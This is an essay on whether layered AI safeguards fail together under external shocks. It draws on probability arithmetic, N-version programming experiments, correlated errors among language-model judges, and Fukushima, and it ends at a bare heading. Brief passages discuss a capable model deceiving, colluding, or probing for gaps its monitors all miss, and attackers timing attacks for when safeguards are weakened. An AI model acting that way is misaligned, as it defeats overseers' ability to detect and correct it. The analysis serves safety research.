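# Do AI safety layers fail together when several external shocks arrive at once?

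## How layered safeguards can fail together

Defense in depth means guarding against a harm with several safeguards, so that the harm occurs only if all of them fail. The idea comes from military strategy, and engineers now rely on it in nuclear power, aviation and computer security. Each safeguard, such as an automated monitor or an outside inspection, is one layer. In the psychologist James Reason's well-known "Swiss cheese model", each layer is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

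AI developers stack their safeguards because no single way of making a model safe works reliably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by an international group of experts. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists this approach, called defense in depth, as a core principle of risk management, but notes that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies defense in depth to a model's whole life, with sealed test environments during research, close monitoring while the company uses the model internally, and protection against misuse after release.

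Layered safeguards work only if the layers seldom fail together. An external shock is a sudden event outside the AI system and its developer, such as a war, a pandemic or a market crash. One shock could weaken several layers at once, and two could weaken them further. Direct evidence on how AI safeguards hold up under several shocks is scarce. Most recorded cases involve a single shock, and many of the better documented cases come from other industries. The logic of joint failure is much clearer than the data, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much joint failure could matter.

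### The five layers

Safety training shapes the model itself. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the first model toward answers the second would score highly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe this method as a default ingredient of current models and point out that it assumes the judges can recognize good behavior.

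Automated monitoring tracks a model while it runs. OpenAI's version checks the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and other programs track the model's internal state. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can page human staff.

Those staff are the next layer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI announced in August 2026. The monitoring tools should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the training run immediately.

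Compute controls limit who can obtain or use the chips and data centers that advanced AI needs. They include export rules for chips and a developer's own means of halting a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Regulators are the final layer, outside the company. California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act both apply to OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces the risks that the two laws cover. It is a safety framework, meaning an AI company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it then applies.

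These layers need different things to keep working. Safety training sits in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A war or a pandemic does not change an existing model's weights, though it could well change how carefully a company trains the next one. A monitor needs constant electricity and computing power. Staff need to be healthy, employed and able to log in, and a regulator needs a budget, legal authority and political backing. So, before looking at any cases, there is no reason to expect one shock to hit all five layers equally hard.

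### Backups and supports

Some safety layers depend on others, so five layers on a diagram can provide fewer than five separate chances to stop a harm. For example, if a monitor's alerts need a person to act on them, the monitor has to raise the alert and the person has to respond. The person makes the monitor useful but doesn't provide a second, independent chance of catching the problem.

In OpenAI's procedure, the monitor raises an alert, the teams decide what to do, and a system such as Control Room carries out the decision. All three steps have to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. The procedure then fails on about 14% of occasions. If any one step could stop a dangerous run alone, all three would fail together on only about one occasion in 8,000. In this example, counting monitoring, staff and the halting system as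 three layers that each work alone would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 1,000.

Good design can reduce this problem. Engineers say a safeguard fails open if the activity it guards continues when the safeguard breaks, and fails closed if the activity stops. OpenAI built Control Room to fail closed, so model output stops if the system goes down. The staff procedure also defaults to stopping when there is doubt. But according to Fortune, the teams have to order that pause themselves. If so, an alert that reaches nobody would leave the run going unless an automatic rule stopped it.

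Failing closed has a drawback too. The safeguard interrupts work every time it breaks down, and if that happens often, a company short of time or money has a reason to switch it off.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

For layers that really are backups, the usual calculation is multiplication. Two layers fail independently when the failure of one makes the failure of the other neither more nor less likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the rule for attacks on AI systems: if each layer misses an attack with some probability, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with the product of those probabilities. Writing q₁ for the failure chance of the first layer, q₂ for the second and so on,

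P(all fail) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their failure rates, which shrinks very fast as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail once in ten billion times.

Dung and Mai then suppose that the ten techniques fail in exactly the same circumstances. The chance that all ten fail is now 10%, and the other nine techniques add nothing. The benefit of adding techniques therefore depends on their independence, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls "the resource that defence in depth spends."

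Real layers lie somewhere between these extremes. When two or more of them fail because of the same event or condition, engineers speak of common-cause failure, and nuclear engineers have long estimated its share of all failures with a number called the beta factor. For external shocks, a more explicit formula is useful. First list the possible states of the world, for example calm, war, pandemic, and war with pandemic. For each state s, multiply the failure chances that the layers have in that state. Then average the results, weighting each by how often its state occurs:

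P(all fail) = Σ P(s) × q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s)

The layers can be perfectly independent within every state and still fail together far more often than the simple product suggests, because in bad states they are all weak at the same time. Two identical layers show why. If each fails with chance q, and q varies with the state of the world, then

P(both fail) = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

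The first term is the product of the layers' average failure rates. The second measures how much the layers' reliability varies between normal conditions and crises, and it can't be negative. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time in all conditions are safer than two that almost never fail in normal conditions but usually fail in a crisis, even if the second pair's long-run average is also 10%.

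For two different layers, the formula uses the covariance of their failure rates instead of the variance, and covariance can be negative. A market crash might make a company lose some of its safety staff but leave it with idle chips to run more monitoring. The two layers would then fail together less often than multiplying their average failure rates would suggest. So the formula does not by itself imply that shocks are bad for a stack of safeguards, because the effect depends on whether they push the layers in the same direction.

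### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system has four safety layers, any one of which can prevent the harm, and faces two possible shocks, each under way 5% of the time. Each layer has a 5% chance of failing in calm conditions, 30% under one shock and 80% under both. Given which shocks are under way, the layers fail independently of one another.

| State of the world | How often, if the shocks are unrelated | How often, if one tends to bring the other | Chance that all four layers fail in that state |
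|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 90.25% | 92% | 0.0006% |
| One shock | 9.5% | 6% | 0.81% |
| Both shocks | 0.25% | 2% | 41% |

When the shocks are unrelated, each layer fails about 7.6% of the time, averaged over all states. All four layers fail together about 0.18% of the time, roughly 55 times the 0.0033% given by multiplying their individual failure rates. Over a year, that means 16 hours without any working safeguard instead of 17 minutes.

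If one shock tends to bring the other, both are present 2% of the time, though each is as common overall as before. The four layers then fail together about 0.87% of the time, or a little over three days a year. That is roughly 210 times the rate you get by multiplying their average failure rates.

Almost all joint failures happen in conditions that seldom occur. When shocks are unrelated, double shocks occur 0.25% of the time but account for 57% of joint failures. When shocks are linked, that share rises to 94%. Calm conditions contribute next to nothing in either case, which makes reliability hard to measure by testing, because most testing happens in calm conditions. A developer who measured the 5% failure rate in ordinary conditions and multiplied it across the layers would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of nearly 290, even with unrelated shocks.

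Adding another identical layer helps surprisingly little. A fifth one cuts joint failure from 0.18% to about 0.11%, whereas the product rule predicts a cut of more than 90%. A much cruder fifth layer, which fails half the time but no more often in a crisis than in calm, cuts joint failure to 0.09%. A layer that fails more often on average can therefore add more protection than a more reliable one, provided that shocks don't raise its failure rate. Dung and Mai reach the same conclusion about research on safety techniques, arguing that methods that fail in different circumstances from the rest often deserve priority over methods that fail less often but in the same circumstances.

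The exact multiples depend heavily on the invented numbers. If each layer fails with probability 0.5 under both shocks, instead of the example's 0.8, the joint failure rate for unrelated shocks drops by about half, to 0.09%. That is still about 30 times the product of the averages. The gap disappears only if the layers barely react to shocks or don't react together, and whether either is true is an empirical question. The example also assumes that layers fail independently within each state. But layers can share weaknesses that have nothing to do with external shocks, as Dung and Mai find for many alignment methods, and those would push the true joint failure rate higher.

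### How a shock reaches a layer

Direct damage is the simplest way for safeguards to fail together. In January 1961 a US B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one of them, the breakup of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last, a low-voltage switch, held. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, use the accident to warn against relying on one layer or a handful. It also shows the danger of common causes, since a single accident disabled three of the four mechanisms within moments. The AI equivalent would be a strike or a fire at a data center that houses both a model's monitor and the system for shutting the model down.

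A shock can also take away a resource that several layers share, even if nothing breaks. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. A shortage of computing power would therefore also cause a shortage of monitoring, unless the company cut the monitored activity at the same rate. Staff are another shared resource, since the same people may investigate alerts, maintain the monitor and answer the regulator's questions.

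Shocks can also make safeguards fail together by shifting priorities and attention away from safety. Developers give up money, time or performance to make a system safe, and this loss is commonly called the "safety tax". Dung and Mai list low willingness or ability to bear this tax among the conditions that could defeat many safety techniques at once. A price war, a funding drought or a race with a rival country could each make a developer less willing to bear it, without any part of the safety system showing a fault. Governments can lose interest in the same way. This kind of failure is probably the hardest to observe, because a safeguard looks the same from outside when someone quietly decides to run it less strictly.

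One event can weaken safeguards through more than one of these routes. When desert locusts swarmed across East Africa in 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic weakened the defenses against them by disrupting supplies of pesticide and equipment and by drawing the world's attention elsewhere. In *Understanding Polycrisis*, Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025) blame both effects for the weak control of the swarms, which were Kenya's worst in 70 years.

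The shocks don't need to strike on the same day. In 2017 Hurricane Irma passed near Puerto Rico and damaged its power grid, but it hit neighboring islands harder, so relief organizers diverted emergency supplies to them. Hurricane Maria arrived two weeks later. Mark and colleagues attribute the inadequate response, and a death toll above 4,000, partly to that sequence. In the formula, "both shocks" must therefore include cases where the second shock arrives while a safeguard is still recovering from the first.

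### Load

This section has so far treated the danger as constant, which is unrealistic. A shock can raise or lower the load, meaning the amount of danger or work that the safeguards must handle. A war might bring more attempts to use AI for cyberattacks. A market crash might reduce the number of large training runs, leaving fewer to monitor. Similarly, carbon emissions fell temporarily during the Covid-19 lockdowns without any improvement in climate policy.

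To calculate expected harm, we therefore multiply each term of the sum by the load in that state. In the example with unrelated shocks, doubling the load whenever both shocks are present raises expected harm by 57%, while halving it lowers expected harm by 28%. A shock that weakens every safeguard can thus still lower the total risk if it shuts down enough of the dangerous activity.

Heavy load can also weaken the layers directly. If a team that can investigate ten alerts a day receives thirty, it skips some and guesses at others. In the formula, the staff layer therefore has a higher chance of failing in the states where load is high.

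### Whether shocks cluster

The rise from 0.18% to 0.87% in the example came entirely from letting one shock bring on another. Researchers who study "polycrisis" think real crises do this. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research center, defines a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement" of crises in several of the world's systems, in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects. One event can set off several crises, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did for both energy and food. A crisis in one system can also weaken another until a modest disturbance pushes it into crisis. And two crises can make each other worse, as when economic turmoil brings nationalist governments to power and their policies deepen the turmoil.

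Critics doubt much of this. They argue, in Mark and colleagues' summary, that people tend to see connections between largely unrelated events, and that crises often prompt new solutions and closer cooperation where the polycrisis view expects further damage. James (2024), writing amid the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, argues that such moments are not new and have historically produced innovations that can bring greater prosperity and security. James also notes that stock markets were booming at the time, which is awkward for anyone who expects every crisis to spread. Mark and colleagues defend the idea of polycrisis, but their historical examples include societies that coped. During the cold centuries of the Little Ice Age, Denmark's government backed experiments in seafaring and canal building, and the country enjoyed something of an economic boom.

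The disagreement is partly about time scales. Innovation and cooperation take months at best and often decades, while a monitor without staff is a problem within the hour. A world that emerges from its crises stronger could still go through a week in which several safeguards are down together. Cooperation might arrive in time to help with emergency supplies or public health, but it is harder to see how it could for a dangerous training run. Neither side offers a probability of one shock bringing another that could replace the invented 0.25% or 2%, and this number affects the example's result the most.

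### Two earlier versions of the argument

The idea that one catastrophe might disable the protection against another predates the current debate about AI. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines a case from climate engineering, in which humanity cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere while still emitting greenhouse gases. The particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stops, temperatures rise by around 2 °C per decade, about ten times the current rate. Because everyone has a strong reason to continue, an interruption looks unlikely unless a pandemic or a nuclear war leaves society unable to keep spraying. The rapid warming then hits people who are already struggling to feed themselves.

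Two features of this scenario apply to other safeguards. First, the underlying danger grows while the safeguard works. Greenhouse gases accumulate while the spraying keeps temperatures down, which makes a later interruption worse. Similarly, a company that comes to trust its monitors with ever more capable models would face greater harm if the monitors failed. Second, and more encouragingly, a safeguard's resilience depends greatly on who runs it. If one small country did the spraying, a local disaster could end it, although other countries might step in. If a broad coalition did it, and many members could continue alone, Baum and colleagues judge that even the Second World War would not have been large enough to stop it. They also allow for shocks that partly cancel out, since soot from burning cities would block some sunlight for a time, but they doubt that this would make survival easier.

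Their paper uses a scenario to show that a chain of events is possible. It doesn't estimate how likely the chain is, and they acknowledge that little is known about this.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies the idea of interacting crises to AI. In this model, AI causes a series of harms, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power, which make each other worse and together lead to or amount to a catastrophe. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve more study. External shocks such as a pandemic or a market crash can arrive whatever AI developers do, but they could combine with the harms AI causes. For example, disinformation spread by AI could erode public support for a regulator, and a war could then destroy what support remained.

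## Do separately built safeguards fail independently? Software versions and alignment methods

The worked example above assumed that safeguards fail independently as long as conditions stay the same, so only shocks made them tend to fail together. If safeguards also tend to fail together on an ordinary day, the true joint failure rate is higher than in the example, even without a shock.

Software engineering offers the cleanest test of this assumption. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers already relied on a two-program form. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs diverged. A railway system around Gothenburg in Sweden switched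 its signals to red when its two programs' outputs differed. Both systems fail closed only when the outputs differ, so they keep running if both programs make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile defense system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those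 of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs at those rates. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. Three or more would have failed together on less than one input, but they did so on 704. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

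Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, from around 1990, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program alone and 0.00004 for three programs voting. If the same programs had failed independently, voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer.

The criticisms came mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students. They objected that the programmers were students on a class project who followed no required development method. They also said that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a task solvable in 327 lines of code left little room for different designs. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates.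 They added that the 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. The critics' larger program, at 1,288 lines, was also tiny by industry standards, they said, and its 64-page specification left less room for diversity because it prescribed many of the algorithms.

Most importantly, the critics had counted identical faults in the code but never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested this on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

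The reply is convincing on the narrow point, and Knight and Leveson claimed no more than that. They didn't say that N-version programming is useless, and they accepted that their result might not extend to other tasks. They also accepted that professional programmers might have produced different results, but saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

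### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

The simplest explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, several students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line from the angle they form. More than one remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too.

Two programs written by people who never spoke to each other are still both weak on the same hard inputs, just as two layers can both be weak in the same crisis, so the common-shock formula applies with inputs in place of states of the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program independently fails on half of these, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together 0.0025% of the time, but in this example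 they fail together 0.25% of the time, which is a hundred times as often.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered two programs built by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own pattern of hard inputs, so how often both programs fail together depends on the covariance of their failure rates, as with two different layers, and that covariance can be negative. If method A fails only on one 1% of inputs and method B only on a different 1%, the two programs never fail together. Keeping teams apart therefore does not secure independence, but making them work differently can in theory do better than independence. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that these models describe the average for randomly chosen pairs of programs, and a particular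 pair may behave quite differently. The same caveat applies to an AI company, which has one particular set of safeguards.

It is also hard to know in advance which differences matter. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the failures came from one geometrical shortcut. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too big. Programs from different tools and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

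Three-way voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence for the technique. But one program that failed 10,469 times inflated the first figure, and any two sound programs outvote it. Without that program, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, and the gain from voting looks much smaller. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made and left most of the shared ones.

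### Seven alignment methods

The same question applies to methods for making AI safe. Dung and Mai take seven of them:

- **Human feedback** trains a model toward answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** replaces the human raters with an AI that applies a written set of principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the student outdoes the teacher.
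- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

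They compare these with seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a method has a real chance of not providing safety:

- **Safety tax:** developers cannot or will not bear the cost of the method.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** models learn early in development to fake agreement with human goals.
- **Collusion:** AIs that should check each other cooperate against people instead.
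- **Emergent misalignment:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is about as difficult as producing it.
- **Bad generalization:** good behavior in training turns into dangerous behavior elsewhere.

In the table, "yes" means that the method is open to the failure mode.

| Method | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
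|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
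| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No (text: possibly) | No (text: possibly) | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build models, but they share almost all their failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same failure modes, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the fact that all three methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and all three need a person or a model to judge its answers. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent methods would provide.

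Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because bad generalization is the only weakness they share in the table. But Dung and Mai know of no leading model that uses debate, and it is unclear whether it works in practice. Methods with different weaknesses can also be hard to combine. Scientist AI needs a new way of training, and iterated amplification teaches a model abilities and good behavior in one process, while current practice teaches them separately.

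The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. This contradiction appears in both the 2025 preprint and the version published in July 2026. A later passage on deception exempts only debate and Scientist AI, which suggests that the table understates the risk for iterated amplification. The text is also more critical of Scientist AI than the table is, calling it vulnerable to capability jumps. These discrepancies don't affect the finding about the three cheap methods.

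The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it "highly exploratory and uncertain." They leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, so the table covers only the first of the five layers, safety training and the design of the model itself. Its yes and no entries can show where to look for correlation but can't measure it, because a shared weakness doesn't always cause joint failures. In the 1986 experiment, four programmers made the same wrong assumption about comparing angles, and each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but that fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Faults that looked unrelated also sometimes produced joint failures.

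Research has revealed at least one overlap between safeguards that their designers had not intended. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, mention "unlearning," which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but other researchers later found that the two methods work in much the same way.

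### The failure mode a shock could trigger

Six of the seven failure modes concern how AI systems behave, how fast they improve or how hard their work is to judge. A pandemic or a market crash does not directly change any of these, although a wartime race could eventually bring faster jumps in capability. Such shocks could directly affect the seventh, low willingness to pay the safety tax, because a company's finances and a government's priorities can change within weeks.

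In the table, the weaknesses of Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from those of the three cheap training methods. These two are also the most exposed to a squeeze on money or time, so a developer that cuts costs in a crisis would probably keep the methods that fail together and drop two that might have worked when the others failed. Representation engineering is a partial exception, since it is also cheap but shares only two of the training methods' weaknesses. For now this is mostly a threat to research, since no leading developer depends on the two expensive methods. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them because such projects don't face the same commercial pressure, but public budgets go through crises too.

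### Language models share mistakes too

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade, train or monitor another, so it matters how often different models make the same errors. Researchers have measured this since 2025 and found that it happens very often.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% on the same measure in a legal test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

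Better models share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even for models from different companies and with different designs, and Goel and colleagues found it in a comparison of 130 models. Knight and Leveson guessed that testing programs removes the mistakes peculiar to one author and leaves the ones that everybody makes. This might also apply to models. If so, making each model more reliable also makes the remaining errors more alike, and adding a second model helps less.

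A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence predicts less than one. Shared difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall in accuracy. The models seem to have blind spots in common that people don't share, which is some reason to keep people among the layers.

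Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are stronger models from three rival companies. Each model picked the better of two answers about 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a set of questions about which answer is safer, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

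Most of these studies look at majority votes, but a safety stack can instead let any one monitor stop a dangerous action, so that harm gets through only when all of them miss it. Extra models still add some protection under that rule. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. However, a system that stops whenever any of 15 monitors objects will very often stop for false alarms.

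Even with two monitors, correlated failures let many more dangerous actions through. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, both miss 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 2.9%, nearly 12 times as much. The 0.56 figure comes from choosing between answers and may not carry over exactly to spotting dangerous behavior, because checking can be easier than doing and a monitor may have information that the monitored model lacks. But if the correlation is anywhere near 0.56, a second monitor catches less than half of what the first one misses.

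When one model checks another, it approves the errors it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. This bias can weaken AI feedback even when models don't collude. Similarity between models also limits training. In Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong training experiments, the student gained more when it differed more from its supervisor.

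Mixing strong and weak models helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models counted as 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five much weaker ones raised this to 3.8. On the safety questions, the mixed group also voted more accurately than the leading models alone. But on the general questions, the three strongest models beat the mixed group, so adding weaker models for independence can reduce accuracy. The benefit of mixing is similar to Littlewood and Miller's point about different methods, and to the earlier example in which a crude fifth layer protected better than another good one.

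### An adversary who looks for the gap

All these rates describe inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Somebody who wants a model's help with a weapon can reword the request until it passes every filter. In the 1986 experiment, such a person would ignore the 998,745 inputs on which at most one program failed and use one of the other 1,255. On this view, there is little point in estimating how often safeguards fail together by chance, because an intelligent adversary will make them do so.

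The objection is right that we can learn almost nothing about a determined attacker by multiplying average failure rates, and less than it seems from measured correlations. But an attacker can only use a gap that exists. None of the million inputs defeated more than eight of the 27 programs, so if a single correct program had been enough to prevent the harm, no attacker could have succeeded with any of them. Safeguards that work differently share fewer gaps, so an attacker has to search longer and makes more failed attempts that somebody may notice. The objection is therefore strongest where the safeguards are similar and the attacker can try many times unobserved, for instance by practicing on a downloaded model with the same blind spots.

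It is also strong when the AI system itself is the adversary. In Dung and Mai's table, deception and collusion are failures of this kind. A capable model that knows how its monitors work could look for behavior that all of them miss, and it might not need many visible attempts to find it.

Attackers can choose when to attack as well as how. In the earlier example with unrelated shocks, all four layers fail together 0.18% of the time overall, but 41% of the time when both shocks are under way. An attacker who can wait for both shocks therefore has a 41% chance of all four layers failing together, however rarely the shocks coincide.

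## Nuclear plants in a tsunami and a war: Fukushima Daiichi and Zaporizhzhia

Nuclear engineers have spent decades trying to estimate how likely safety systems are to fail together, because a reactor stays dangerous after it shuts down. The chain reaction ends within seconds, but its radioactive products keep decaying, and their heat melts the fuel unless something carries it away. Most plants use pumps for this, and the pumps need electricity. A plant therefore has power lines from the grid, diesel generators in case the lines fail, and batteries that keep the instruments and valves working if the generators fail too.

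### The beta factor

The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that also strike its twins. Suppose each generator in a group fails with probability q. A fraction β of those failures disables the whole group at once, and the rest happen independently. For n generators,

P(all fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

Suppose each generator fails to start 1% of the time and the beta factor is 5% (both numbers are invented). Two generators then both fail about 0.059% of the time, roughly six times the 0.01% given by multiplying their individual failure rates. A third generator lowers this to just above 0.05%, a floor that adding more of the same generator can't get below. With 12 generators, multiplying gives one joint failure in a trillion trillion attempts, while the beta-factor formula still gives one in 2,000.

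To use the formula, an analyst first decides which components to group together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says that components in a group are usually similar in ways such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The analyst then estimates β from records of past failures. This works for a bad batch of parts or a maintenance error repeated on every machine, but much less well for rare disasters, which hardly appear in the records. Analysts therefore usually model floods and fires separately. A flood can also disable a generator, a switchboard and a battery together, though no analyst would have grouped them.

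### How Fukushima Daiichi lost its power

At 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's east coast. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and they shut down automatically, as designed. The other three were already shut down for inspection. The plant lost all six of its external power lines. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan attributes such losses at plants in the region mainly to shaking, which damaged insulators and similar equipment. The emergency diesel generators then started and supplied power for about 50 minutes.

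The tsunami then overran a 5.7-meter sea wall and left the site with a single working generator, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hirose (2024) lists 12 emergency generators, of which the only survivor was one of three at Unit 6.

The generators failed for different reasons. Most stood in basements and were cooled with seawater from pumps on the shore, which the wave wrecked. Three newer generators were air-cooled, so they didn't need those pumps. Two of them still worked after the flood, but their switchgear, the cabinets that route electricity, was in a flooded basement. The third, the survivor at Unit 6, stood on higher ground, and its switchgear also survived.

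The plant thus already had some diversity, which removed one shared weakness (the shore pumps) but left another (the basements). Separately written software also had shared weaknesses.

The water also reached the batteries at Units 1 and 2. Their control rooms went dark and most instruments stopped working, so the operators lost information as well as equipment. Unit 1 had a cooling system, the isolation condenser, that could run without pumps. But its control circuits treated a loss of battery power as a possible sign of a broken pipe, so they closed its valves and shut off the cooling. For hours, people managing the accident believed the condenser was still running. Unit 1's fuel began to melt that evening.

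Unit 3's batteries stood higher and survived. Steam-driven pumps cooled Unit 3 for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for almost three days, and then the fuel in both reactors melted too. The accident also spread from unit to unit. On March 12 a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 wrecked a power cable that workers had just laid from a generator truck to Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 later flowed through shared exhaust pipes into Unit 4, whose building exploded on March 15, although its reactor contained no fuel.

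Fukushima is one of the few well-documented cases of two linked shocks. The earthquake disabled the grid lines, and the tsunami it caused disabled most of the backup power. Because the two shocks were linked, multiplying the chance of losing the grid by the chance of a flood in the basements would have badly understated the risk of both happening together.

Japan's parliamentary inquiry did not rule out that the earthquake had damaged cooling pipes at Unit 1 before the tsunami hit, but the government's inquiry and most later investigations attributed the loss of cooling to the tsunami.

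Three neighboring plants avoided meltdowns but came much closer to disaster than that outcome suggests. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan notes that Onagawa and Fukushima Daini each kept one external power line. Tokai Daini lost external power and ran on diesel generators. At Fukushima Daini, the wave destroyed most of the pumps that carried heat to the sea, and around 200 workers had to lay some nine kilometers of heavy cable by hand to power the remaining pumps. This was possible because the plant still had a live power source to connect the cable to.

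### The layers outside the fence

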